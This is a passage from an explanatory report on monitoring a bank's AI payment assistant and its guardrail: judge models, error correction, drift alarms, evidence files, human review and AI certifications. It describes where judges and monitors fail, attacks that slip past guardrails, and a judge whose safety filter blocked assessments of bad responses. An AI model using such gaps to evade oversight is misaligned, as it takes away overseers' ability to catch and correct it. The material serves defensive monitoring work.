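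### Labelling live messages with a judge model

All of these methods except probes produce messages that somebody has to label. People label slowly, so many companies use a judge model for the first pass. Uber's procedure is a good one to copy. Uber shows the assistant's policy and the interaction, but not the guardrail's decision, to a model stronger than the guardrail, and asks whether the policy permits the interaction. People then settle every case where the judge and the guardrail disagree and a sample of those where they agree. A label counts towards an error rate only after this step.

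Hiding the guardrail's decision from the judge prevents the judge from simply following it, and human labellers need the same protection. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the labelling form showed them the judge's verdict, which the study lists as a weakness because it pulls their labels towards that verdict.

People need to read a sample of the agreements too, because the judge and the guardrail can both be wrong about the same message. Suppose they agree on 4,850 of 5,000 messages and disagree on 150. If people read only the 150, they will never see a violation that both allowed. If they also read 300 of the agreements and find no errors, the 3/n rule still gives an upper bound of 1% on the error rate, or about 48 errors among the 4,850 agreements. That could be more than the number of errors the guardrail made in the disagreements.

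Uber also limits how many live examples come from any one source, so a single persistent attacker can't dominate the sample. The procedure can't correct a mistake in the policy, because the judge and the guardrail use the same policy.

### How judges go wrong

Judge models do fairly well on clear cases. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models follow the norms of scientific research, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each matched the majority of three human labellers on about 91% of responses. Agreement was lowest for prompts that hid their purpose. The two judges agreed with each other on 96% of a larger set, more often than either agreed with people. This suggests that they share some errors and that a second judge is a poor substitute for a human check.

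Banking is one of the harder subjects for LLM judges to assess. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges recognised violent content better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Attacks make judges less reliable still. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people checked judges' verdicts on answers that attacks had elicited from models, and the judges did no better than chance on average.

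Judges also err in different directions. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 3.5 to judge 855 responses from assistants with a memory of earlier conversations. The judge caught 175 of the 177 unsafe responses but also flagged 112 of the 678 safe ones. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 165,000 of the bank's legitimate messages a day. *UDHRBench* (2026), a test based on human rights, found the opposite tendency in three judges. One of them, Fanar, missed between 5 and 20 violations for every false flag, depending on the instructions. One judge's built-in safety filter also blocked some assessments, and did so more often when the response was bad. People should label these cases, because dropping them from the bank's statistics would leave out many violations.

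A judge can notice a problem that never gets reported. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an assistant that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. A judge scored each conversation, and a separate automatic gate decided whether it had failed. In one batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects and the gate reported none. In another batch, people found nine recurring problems and the gate caught two.

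The judge had recorded much more than that, noting a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 concerned order confirmations or cart contents, and the judge filed 113 of them under "brand voice". It could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it had no suitable category. The scores also did not affect the gate, which responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks.

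The exact rates probably don't apply elsewhere, because a program generated the conversations and favoured the long, complicated ones that the gate handles worst. But the bank could easily make the same mistake. It should give its judge a category for every rule in the policy and plant a violation to confirm that a flag reaches a person. The judge also needs the whole conversation and the payment record, since many of the coffee assistant's defects could be found only by comparing one turn with another.

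Human reviewers also miss defects. When two people separately reviewed the same 80 conversations from the coffee assistant, one found defects in 15 and the other in nine, including eight that both flagged. In seven of the eight conversations they disagreed on, the defect was real and one reviewer had missed it.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

If the bank knows how often its judge is wrong, it can correct the judge's totals. It needs two figures. Sensitivity is the share of violations that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of legitimate messages that it leaves alone. The flagged messages are a mixture of real violations and false flags:

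flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the bank's judge has a sensitivity of 90% and flags 1.1% of a large random sample of all incoming messages, including those the guardrail blocked. The estimated number of violations then depends heavily on the judge's specificity.

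| Specificity | Estimated true rate | Violations a day |
|---|---|---|
| 98.8% | −0.11% | Impossible |
| 98.9% | 0% | 0 |
| 99.0% | 0.11% | 1,124 |
| 99.2% | 0.34% | 3,363 |

Changing the specificity from 99.0% to 99.2% triples the estimated rate of real violations. At 99.0%, false flags account for about 1% of messages and real violations for only 0.1%, so a small error in the first figure can be larger than the second figure itself.

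Specificity is itself an estimate, based on messages that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include that uncertainty. When the judge has labelled so many messages that sampling error no longer matters, the 95% margin is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √[(1 − t)² × sp(1 − sp) ÷ m₀ + t² × se(1 − se) ÷ m₁] ÷ (se + sp − 1)

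Here t is the estimated true rate, se is sensitivity and sp is specificity. To measure the judge, people have labelled m₀ legitimate messages and m₁ violations. When violations are rare, t² is tiny and almost all the uncertainty comes from specificity, so the bank should label mostly legitimate messages. With 1,000 labelled legitimate messages, the margin is about 0.7 percentage points, six times the estimate of 0.11%, and even with 38,000 it is as large as the estimate.

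Among the 989,000 allowed messages, the judge would find 18 of the 20 misses but also raise about 9,900 false flags, so this is not a workable way to count misses.

The correction works much better on blocked messages, where violations are more common. If the judge flags 12.6% of them as real violations, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the corrected share is 8.9%. Raising the specificity by the same 0.2 points changes that share only to 9.2%.

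Even with common events, the correction needs enough labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated specificity on one dataset from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 94 labels to estimate a specificity of 96.8%, with a plausible range of about 91% to 99%, and carried that uncertainty through to its results. When a judge or gate flags nothing, as with the 100 coffee orders, the formula can't recover the true rate however many labels there are.

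The judge's error rates can also change with the system it is judging. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used judges to compare two models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On the biology questions, one judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 for the first model's answers and 0.38 for the second's, where 0 is no better than chance. When Fiedler applied the judge's error rates on one model to both, one comparison confidently ranked the worse model first. The bank should therefore measure its judge again after changing its main model, before comparing the new error rates with the old ones.

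### Alarms that go off by chance

Reading and judging messages takes time, so companies also set automatic alarms for drift. The bank might track the average length of messages, the share in each language and the distribution of guardrail scores, and raise an alarm when one of them differs significantly from what it was in a reference period.

If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 20 independent checks have a 64% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of checks. Each check then has a cut-off of 0.25%, and the chance of at least one false alarm across all 20 falls to about 5%. If the checks run daily, that chance is still 78% over 30 days.

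*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) compares five common drift detectors. The Population Stability Index (PSI) sorts values into bands and compares the share in each. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test (KS) compares the whole distribution of one measurement. LSDD and MMD compare several measurements together, and adversarial validation trains a classifier to tell old records from new ones. Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring on a table of census records and ran the simulation five times. In one version nothing changed, so every alarm was false. In the other, people's recorded ages gradually shifted by up to 20 years.

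| Detector | False-alarm days out of 30, with 50 records a day | False-alarm days out of 30, with 200 records a day | Days with an alarm during a 20-year shift | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 1.6 | 84% | 2.6 days |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 90% | 2.0 days |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 74% | 3.6 days |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 0.4 | 46% | 6.4 days |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0% | Never detected |

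With only 50 records, PSI raised an alarm every day because the shares in ten bands vary a lot by chance in such a small sample. MMD had a low false-alarm rate because it detected nothing. A low false-alarm rate is therefore not a reason to choose a detector until someone has tested it on a real or simulated change. For a smaller shift of five years, even KS raised an alarm on only 30% of days.

Singh also concludes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduces false alarms, but the detailed results show the same number with and without it. Fourteen uncorrected KS tests a day should have produced a false alarm on about half of the days, but the experiment had false alarms on fewer than one day in 30. The software may already have applied a correction in both versions.

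With a million messages a day, a KS test is too sensitive for the bank. It can detect a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points between two distributions, so the usual weekend change in traffic would set it off. The bank should compare each Sunday with earlier Sundays and decide how large a change is worth investigating, whatever its statistical significance. A drift alarm shows only that the traffic has changed, and guardrail errors may not have increased. Drift tests can also miss serious failures, because a scam with 100 messages a day could do great harm without noticeably changing any of these measures.

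### Checking repeatedly without crying wolf

Monitoring is continuous, so the bank needs a test that stays reliable however often staff check the results. *Who Drifted* (2026) reports that a standard 5% test, repeated after every new observation, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs without drift on one dataset and 67% on another. A method designed for repeated checking raised one in 3% of such runs and still detected between 83% and 100% of real changes.

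Such methods keep a running score of the evidence. Suppose the bank has a set of difficult probes, of which the guardrail normally misses 2%, and wants to know if the rate rises to 10%. The score starts at 1. Each miss multiplies it by 5 (10% ÷ 2%), because a miss is five times as likely at the higher rate. Each correct block multiplies it by 0.92 (90% ÷ 98%). The alarm sounds when the score reaches 20, which is 1 ÷ 0.05. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains that if nothing has changed, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, no matter how long the monitoring lasts.

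Two misses at the very start would raise the score to 25 and trigger the alarm. After ten correct blocks, the score is 0.43, and it would take three misses in a row to trigger the alarm. After 200 probes at the normal miss rate, the score is typically below 0.0001, so a later deterioration takes a long time to detect. The bank can restart the score every month, but each restart brings a new 5% chance of a false alarm.

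*Who Drifted* also uses this kind of score to tell a change in the system from a change in the judge. In its method, the judge regularly evaluates items that people have already labelled. If its verdicts on those items shift, the judge has changed, and the bank shouldn't adjust its guardrail in response.

The response to an alarm matters as much as the alarm's accuracy. *Recursive Governance* proposes responding in two stages. When a drift score passes its threshold, a person reviews a sample of recent cases while the system keeps running. The company takes the system offline only if the score exceeds one and a half times the threshold, or if nobody resolves the first alarm within a set number of days. This lets the bank use a sensitive threshold, since most false alarms take only an hour of reading to resolve. After a failed probe for a severe violation, the bank should skip the first stage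 and immediately cut off the assistant's access to payments.

The same work shows that a monitor can raise false alarms if its threshold is set with different sample sizes from those it uses live. In its simulation, the threshold was set by comparing two halves of a validation set, 250 cases each, but the live monitor compared all 500 cases with the latest 100. The smaller live sample varied more, so the monitor flagged about 90% of the highest-risk systems that had not changed. Setting the threshold with samples of 500 and 100 removed the problem.

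### What practitioners find difficult

NIST collected problems like these in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), also known as NIST AI 800-4. In 2025 it held three workshops, for 33 people from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 members of its AI consortium. Staff sorted the participants' comments, together with excerpts from 87 papers, into six categories of monitoring. Applied to the bank's guardrail, the categories raise questions such as these:

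| Category | Question for the bank |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the guardrail still block what the policy forbids? |
| Operational | Does every message reach it, and does it reply in time? |
| Human factors | Do customers understand a block and read the payment screen? |
| Security | Can attackers get past it? |
| Compliance | Does it enforce the current law and company rules? |
| Large-scale impacts | Do its errors harm some groups of customers more than others? |

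Several of the gaps that participants reported concern the methods above. Participants lacked reliable labels for live data, and one of the papers describes such labels as often late, costly or unavailable. They were unsure how to set a baseline and how far a measure should move before anyone acts. They also had no settled view on how to divide the work between judge models and people.

Matching logs was another difficulty, because the parts of one system often run in different places. A payment request at the bank passes through the app, the guardrail, the supplier's model and the payment system. Unless all four record the same reference number, staff investigating a theft may be unable to match the guardrail's decision to the payment.

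Feedback from users was unreliable too. One participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. Companies also have little reason to publish their incidents, and each public database uses its own criteria, so the bank may not hear about an attack that has succeeded elsewhere.

Human factors came up more often in the workshop comments than in the papers, while security got more attention in the papers. Researchers may therefore be neglecting some of practitioners' concerns. But Rao and colleagues collected opinions and didn't test any monitoring methods, so their work is better evidence of what makes monitoring difficult than of how to address those difficulties.

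### How much of a conversation to keep

Monitoring depends on stored conversations, and a bank's conversations contain account numbers, debts and family disputes. Participants in the NIST workshops asked how to review logs without invading users' privacy. Even after names are removed, the time and details of an event can identify a person.

Uber keeps raw text out of its routine statistics. When it retains content for investigation, it takes only a sample, removes or masks what it doesn't need, restricts who can read it and deletes it on a schedule. Ryt Bank discards the conversation when the session ends, which rules out most of the reviews described above.

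Masking can remove evidence that reviewers need. If the software replaces every account number with the same asterisks, a reviewer can't tell whether the assistant disclosed the customer's own balance or another customer's. The bank can instead use consistent substitutes, such as "customer A" and "customer B", and separately store the key that links them to real customers.

Deletion causes a similar conflict. If the bank deletes text after 30 days, it can't investigate a theft that a customer reports in the tenth week. It can keep the guardrail's score, verdict and version number for longer than the text, and save the full conversation if someone complains before it is deleted.

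The bank also has to choose which text to keep before it knows what went wrong. If it keeps only the messages that a detector flagged, it loses the violations that every detector scored as safe. A random 1% sample of allowed messages would contain almost 300,000 messages over 30 days, but only about six of the month's 600 misses.

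## What evidence shows that a guardrail is working, and who should judge it?

At the end of a quarter, somebody has to decide whether the bank's test results, reviewers' notes, probe results and logs justify keeping the assistant in service. Auditors would ask whether the guardrail is well designed and whether it operates effectively. It is well designed if it would keep the risk within its limit when it works as described. It operates effectively if it did work as described throughout a stated period.

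A guardrail can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Microsoft's policy for keeping confidential emails out of Copilot was reasonably designed, but a code error stopped it from working on two mail folders for weeks. A guardrail could also check every message for a year, with no outages or unapproved edits, and still miss 15% of violations. It would have operated as intended, but its design could not meet the bank's 2% limit.

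To show that the design is good, the bank needs the exact guardrail configuration, its error rates on withheld test messages, proof of what happens during a time-out, and a list of every route by which a message can reach the main model. It also needs records from the whole period to show that the guardrail operated. These include how many messages arrived each day and how many of them the guardrail checked, which configuration was running, which probes got through, and what staff did about each alarm.

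A policy document does not prove that a guardrail is switched on or that it works. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* describes a handbook on guardrails that Singapore's banking association published in March 2026. The handbook is based on more than 30 uses of generative AI at the association's members, and an accompanying spreadsheet lists guardrails, the stage at which to apply each one, and specific controls. The list looks like a good starting point for designing guardrails, but a bank could copy it into its policy without switching any of them on.

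A supplier's benchmark score is weak evidence about a guardrail's design and no evidence about its operation, because the score comes from messages other than the deploying company's and often from a different configuration. A count of blocked messages shows that a guardrail was running, but not how many of those messages were violations. A total of 10,970 blocks a day could include 980 violations or 800.

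Auditors often test whether a guardrail was operating by checking a sample of dates. Suppose a fault disables the guardrail for 28 days of the year. An auditor who checks 25 days at random has about a 13% chance of missing the fault. Evenly spaced quarterly tests would miss it 69% of the time, and an annual test would miss it 92% of the time. The bank can do better than any of these because its software can, every day, compare the messages received with the messages checked.

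### An evidence file for the assistant

The bank collects its evidence in one file. *Response to Consultation*, by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), has a sensible list of what to record for a high-risk use, which the bank can use as a guide. AIUC is a US startup that certifies AI agents and sells insurance for them, and it discloses that it profits when firms buy outside assurance. It was responding to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, after FSB (2026) proposed 12 sound practices for financial firms that use AI.

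Suppose the bank has improved its guardrail enough to meet its limits. Its file for April to June might look like this:

| Entry | What the bank records |
|---|---|
| Claim and scope | Configuration 14 misses at most 2% of all violations and 0.2% of severe ones, and blocks at most 0.1% of legitimate messages. The claim covers typed English messages in the mobile app |
| Configuration tested | Classifier, policy text, thresholds, rules, time-out behaviour and main model version, with a checksum |
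| Test results, with upper 95% limits | Missed 61 of 4,000 violations (1.5%, limit 1.9%) and 3 of 3,900 severe violations (0.08%, limit 0.2%). Blocked 38 of 50,000 legitimate messages (0.08%, limit 0.1%) |
| Live estimates | About 770 false blocks a day. Reviewers found 160 misses in the quarter, two of them severe. The total number of misses is unknown |
| Probes | The guardrail blocked 18,199 of 18,200 |
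| Changes | Two new pattern rules, both tested. No change to the main model |
| Incidents | On 9 May, 2% of messages skipped the input check for six hours |
| Exceptions | 40 business customers may pay up to $2,000 a day until 31 July |
| Known gaps | Few long conversations in the test set. No tests in other languages |
| Owner | The head of mobile banking |
| Expiry | 30 September, or the day the main model changes |

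Reviewers read only a small part of the traffic, so the live count of misses can disprove the claim but not confirm it. The bank's limit of 20 misses a day comes to 1,820 over the quarter, and only a count above that would show that the guardrail had exceeded its limit.

The incident affected about 5,000 messages, of which about five would be violations at the usual base rate. Staff can run all 5,000 through the guardrail afterwards and read what it flags. The exception for the 40 customers with a higher payment cap also needs attention, because the validators tested a cap of $500 and their results do not cover higher ones.

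For payments, the bank should keep records of what the assistant did and give little weight to the main model's account of its reasoning. AIUC points out that the FSB's draft suggests in several places logging such reasoning, but an annex warns that it may not reflect the steps the model took. Staff also have nothing to check the model's explanation against, whereas they can check a logged payment request against the payment system's ledger.

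### From evidence to a decision

The file leads to one of four decisions. The bank sets the thresholds for them before the quarter begins.

| Decision | Threshold | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | All test results are within their limits, and staff have explained every allowed probe | The assistant keeps all its functions until the expiry date |
| Repair | False blocks exceed 1,000 a day, or the overall miss rate exceeds 2% | The assistant stays in service, and engineers have 30 days to fix the guardrail |
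| Restrict | Staff confirm four severe misses in 30 days, cannot explain an allowed probe, or let the file expire | The assistant answers questions about fees only |
| Withdraw | Staff confirm eight severe misses in 30 days, or harm continues after a restriction | The bank switches the assistant off |

If more than one threshold applies, the bank takes the strictest decision. On the figures above, it would continue.

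The threshold of four comes from the bank's tolerance of one severe miss every ten days, or three in 30 days. If staff discover about half of all severe misses, a guardrail exactly at that limit would produce an average of 1.5 confirmed misses every 30 days. It would produce four or more in about 7% of 30-day periods, and eight or more in about 0.02%. These chances assume the misses are independent. If one attacker causes all four, they are weaker evidence about the guardrail's general miss rate, but the bank should still restrict the assistant while that attacker is active.

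Restricting the assistant when its evidence file expires gives the people who want to use it a reason to renew the evidence. Otherwise, they could leave an old file in place for years.

AIUC asked the FSB to publish a case in which a firm restricted, delayed or rejected a system because the evidence was too weak. Such a case would be more useful to other banks than another success story, because it would show how weak the evidence has to be before a firm limits or stops a deployment.

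### Setting out the argument

Good results can still fail to support a claim if the reasoning that connects them is missing a necessary step. An assurance case is a written argument that makes the steps visible by setting out the claim, why the evidence supports it, and what would defeat it.

Take the claim that the assistant lets through no more than one severe violation every ten days. The argument is that about 50 severe violations arrive each day and the guardrail misses at most 0.2% of them, or 0.1 a day. That depends on five steps:

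| Step in the argument | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 severe violations arrive each day | Confirmed blocks and fraud investigations | Fraud staff find many more |
| Every message reaches the guardrail | Daily counts and probes | A route that the logs do not cover |
| The guardrail misses at most 0.2% in tests | 3 misses in 3,900 tests | Many test messages turn out to be rewordings of the same few ideas |
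| Live attempts resemble the test messages | Comparison with violations found in live traffic | A new kind of attack |
| The running configuration is the one tested | Daily checksums | The supplier changes its model without notice |

If 250 severe violations arrive each day instead of 50, the assistant lets through one every two days, even though every test result is correct. More testing would not show how many violations are attempted, so the bank would do better to spend the money on counting them.

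If the bank is 90% confident in each of the five steps and they are independent, it can be only 59% confident that all of them hold.

AIUC gives a shorter example for an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. The firm sets out which payment tools the agent may use and up to what amount, and keeps the configuration and logs that show these limits are in place. An outside tester then tries to make the agent break the limits. The firm records the result, any fix and the remaining risk, and decides for itself whether that risk is acceptable.

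The people who write an assurance case usually want it to succeed, so they look for evidence that supports each step and may list only defeaters they can easily dismiss. The bank can reduce this problem by having its validators write the last column and choose which defeaters to investigate.

### When does "a person checks it" count?

Many firms would also argue that an employee or customer catches whatever the guardrail misses. Morrison Foerster explains that the OCC distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an output or action before it takes effect, from a human on the loop, who watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene.

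According to Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, executives at the Bank of England and the FSB questioned in May 2026 how much weight human-in-the-loop review deserves, and suggested that it matters more for a firm to retain overall accountability. One practical reason for doubt, given in Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), is that an AI agent typically goes through hundreds of cycles of deciding and acting before a person sees the output, if anyone sees it at all.

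Even a person who sees every output may catch few errors. Suppose employees review 2,000 model-drafted letters a day, 20 of which contain a serious error. If they reject four letters a day, they catch at most 20% of the letters with serious errors.

Before the bank counts this review as a control, it should test the employees as it would test a guardrail. It can mix letters with known errors into the real ones, without telling the reviewers which are planted, and remove the planted letters before any reach customers. If reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 60% and 78%. The bank also needs to know how many good letters they reject, how much time they have, and whether they catch fewer errors late in the day. If five people share 2,000 letters over an eight-hour shift, they have 72 seconds for each letter, which may not be enough to check a fee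 against the schedule.

For a human on the loop, speed matters most. If the assistant handles 20,000 payments a day, or about 14 a minute, an employee who takes half an hour to notice a fault and stop the system would let more than 400 payments through. The bank can measure this response time with unannounced drills, and AIUC recommends testing whether staff can pause an agent or cut off its access.

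The bank's confirmation screen relies on customers to notice errors, but the bank can't test this by deceiving them with real money. It can instead give volunteers test accounts and show some of them a payment to the wrong person. If only 65% notice, the screen would let through about a third of such errors, and the bank would need another check on new recipients.

Human review can still be useful even though the officials prefer accountability. Naming a responsible manager doesn't stop payments by itself, but it gives the head of mobile banking a reason to find out whether anybody reads the screen.

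### Who should judge the evidence?

The engineers who built the guardrail know best how it fails, but they also want to release it. AIUC therefore recommends several levels of review. The team that runs the system presents its evidence, and independent validators challenge the risk tier, test plan and thresholds. Internal audit then checks whether the process is sound and whether people follow it. A firm brings in outside reviewers when its own staff lack the necessary skill, independence or access.

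At the bank, the validators can delay a release, and internal auditors examine past decisions. If the validators have approved 40 releases in a row without delaying one, the auditors should find out whether all 40 were good or the validators felt unable to object.

Outside testers can find problems that everyone inside the firm has missed. Frontier Model Forum (2025), published by an industry body for advanced AI developers, explains that outsiders may choose their own test methods, which shows whether a safety conclusion holds up under a different test. They can also do work that the firm doesn't have enough people to do.

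Independence has drawbacks too. Outsiders need time to learn how the system works, and in Singapore's assurance pilot, testers had little time to run the tests after deciding what to test. Outsiders may also need to read customers' conversations, which creates another way for private data to leak. A validator who doesn't understand the classifier may ask for more documents because they are easier to judge than thresholds.

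Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* tells auditors to confirm that the people who manage AI systems do not control the assessment, and that an independent assessment takes place at least once a year and covers outside suppliers. Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*, for firms that build AI applications, also calls for assessments after significant changes. This suits the bank better because the system's main model may change twice in a year.

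Independent people can still make the same mistakes if they use the same tools. MSP Advisory's *Response to Consultation*, another reply to the FSB, warns that controls can fail together across the financial system just as trading models can. If the bank's validators and its outside testers use the same judge model, they will probably miss the same violations. AIUC, which would gain from a concentrated market, concedes that reliance on a few assurance firms or test methods could produce "correlated false confidence".

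Brundage (2026) argues that outside scrutiny of AI is less rigorous than that of consumer products or company accounts. EthicAI's *Response to Consultation* reports a gap between what organisations attest to and what they do. EthicAI, a British firm, sells independent assurance, so it has an interest in finding such a gap, but it also sees inside more organisations than most critics do.

### Evidence from a supplier that discloses little

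Suppose the bank rents its guardrail from a supplier that will not reveal the model or the test data. The bank can still measure the guardrail's error rates, because it needs only its own labelled messages and the guardrail's verdicts. But it cannot find out from the outside whether the supplier trained the guardrail on similar messages, what changes the supplier plans, or which failures other customers have had.

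The supplier can answer some of these questions without revealing its model. The bank should ask for test results as counts for each kind of violation, with the version, date, policy and threshold. "We missed 6 of 400 requests for another person's data" is far more useful than "99% accurate". The bank should also ask for a summary of recent incidents, including how long each lasted and who discovered it.

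If the supplier considers its test data too sensitive for customers, an outside assessor can examine the data under a confidentiality agreement and report the findings. Several banks could share the cost. The banks would then depend on the assessor's judgement, so the assessor needs to state in the report what it examined, how many tests it ran and what it was not allowed to see.

The bank also has to protect its withheld test messages. Each time it sends them to the supplier's servers, the supplier could store and train on them, and the next test would then overstate how well the guardrail works. The contract should forbid this, and the bank should replace part of the test set each time in case the supplier breaks the contract.

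When important questions remain unanswered, the bank can limit the damage a failure could do. A guardrail with an uncertain miss rate may be acceptable for questions about fees but not as the main protection for payments.

### What a certificate attests

Suppliers often answer questions about their guardrails with a certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and procedures. Accredited bodies issue the certificates, and a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for those bodies (ISO/IEC, 2025). SOC 2 is an audit report on a service company's controls over matters such as security, under rules from the AICPA, the US professional body for accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period.

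AIUC-1, which AIUC launched in 2025, applies to a particular AI agent. An outside, AIUC-accredited auditor examines the controls, and AIUC runs technical tests and issues the certificate. Schellman was the first such auditor. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* shows that the British standards and certification company now audits for AIUC-1 as well as certifying firms under ISO/IEC 42001.

| | What the assessor judges | What the bank still doesn't know |
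|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How the supplier manages AI across the organisation | Whether any particular guardrail catches violations |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | Whether the supplier's general controls worked over a period | How the guardrail handles risks specific to AI agents |
| AIUC-1 certificate | Controls and test results for a particular agent | The error rates on the bank's own messages |

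The July 2026 text of AIUC-1 requires outside experts to test an agent at least every three months for harmful answers, answers outside its job, invented facts, misuse of tools and other high-risk outputs the company has defined. It is much less strict about measuring the guardrail itself. Companies should set thresholds for filters on incoming messages according to the type and severity of the risk, but checking the filters' false positives and false negatives is optional. Monitoring live outputs for each type of risk and flagging high-risk outputs for a person to review are also optional.

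The text also says that companies should define which changes need formal approval, and gives a 10% change in test performance as an example. The bank would need a far lower threshold. If its guardrail's catch rate fell from 98% to 89%, the change would be under 10%, but misses would rise from 20 to 110 a day.

### Paperwork or regular testing?

Critics say certificates like these reward paperwork. Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that documents alone can satisfy some of AIUC-1's controls for safety and harm to society. The standard's wording supports this, as a company must "implement or document" guardrails against misuse for cyberattacks, which means a description may be enough.

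Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, also objects to how the scheme is set up. The supplier decides which agent to certify and chooses its own auditor, so auditors that want repeat business have a reason to be lenient. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells insurance to the companies that pass. Zeltser compares this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took payment from the companies they rated. Another concern is that AIUC, by Schellman's description, helps the company fix its gaps before testing the results.

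AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since they would lose money when a certified agent causes damage. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of the loss AIUC itself would bear. If another insurer paid the claims and AIUC earned a fee for each policy, AIUC would have more to gain from certifying many agents. Insurance also gives little incentive to prevent harms that nobody claims for, such as a leaked balance that the neighbour never learns about.

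The better argument for AIUC-1 is that it forces companies to let outsiders test their agents every quarter. These tests may miss some brief faults, but they can catch others that a document cannot reveal. The tests must also continue after the certificate is issued, when the company's own staff may have moved on to another project.

CFO Dive reports that the certification of aIQ Capture, a tool from the accounting firm KPMG, involved more than 900 technical tests covering invented facts, high-risk subjects, unsafe content and hidden instructions, among other scenarios. An executive said the tests revealed no critical or major vulnerabilities. Even if all 900 had tested one kind of severe violation and the tool had passed every time, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.33%, above the bank's limit of 0.2%. With 180 tests for each of five kinds, the upper bound for each would be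 1.7%. The executive's statement also doesn't rule out minor failures.

In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC launched a joint certification (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*). The accountants' involvement partly answers Zeltser's complaint that AIUC-1 rested on AIUC's authority alone, but the conflict of interest remains if AIUC continues to write the standard, run the tests and sell the insurance.

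On balance, the critics are right about the certificate, but AIUC is right about the testing. The bank should therefore ask a certified supplier for its latest quarterly results, including the number of tests and failures for each kind of violation. Zeltser also advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. A supplier might have certified an assistant that answers questions and sold the bank one that also makes payments.

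## What do regulators expect, and does model risk management suit generative AI?

Government bank examiners may also ask to see the assistant's evidence file. Their expectations vary by country and, in the United States, by the kind of AI. Since April 2026, the main US guidance on model risk has excluded generative AI, and people in banking disagree about whether that removed an obstacle or left a gap.

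### What the 2011 guidance asked for

The Federal Reserve's 2011 letter *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known to bankers as SR 11-7, names three core elements of validation: conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis. A fourth idea, effective challenge, applies to all three. The letter is no longer in force, but its four ideas are still a good way to organise the checks on a guardrail.

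Conceptual soundness means that the design makes sense and that evidence supports it. A guardrail can score well without being conceptually sound. DynaGuard, the guard model that usually kept enforcing a rule researchers had deleted, might score well on a bank's current policy. But if it isn't applying that policy, it may score worse after the bank edits the policy. Validators should also ask whether the guardrail receives the whole conversation and whether every payment passes through it.

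Ongoing monitoring includes checking that the bank has installed the model correctly. Any use beyond the original scope, such as voice messages, needs its own check. The letter also suggests benchmarking, which means comparing a model's outputs with those of an alternative. The bank does this when it runs a second detector over messages that its guardrail allowed.

Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what actually happened. The bank can do this well for false blocks. From its tests, it expects about 760 false blocks a day and, at a miss rate of 1.5%, about 985 correct ones, so about 44% of blocked messages should be legitimate. If staff read 300 blocked messages at random, they should find about 131 legitimate ones, and the count should rarely fall outside 114 to 148 by chance. If they find 180, either the guardrail is blocking more legitimate messages than expected or fewer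 violations are arriving, and the bank has to find out which.

Misses are much harder to count in live traffic. For problems like this, where validators lack the data for a key test, the 2011 letter told banks to inform senior management and to compensate, for example by restricting the model's use or relying on other controls. The assistant's $500 payment limit is one such control.

Effective challenge is critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them fixed. According to the letter, it depends on incentives, competence and influence. Some expert testers felt that OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o was slightly off. They had the competence, but OpenAI released the update anyway. Even a skilled validator has the wrong incentive if their bonus depends on the launch date.

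### The April 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced this guidance. The OCC issued the new text as Bulletin 2026-13. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, keeps all four ideas but is less specific about how to apply them.

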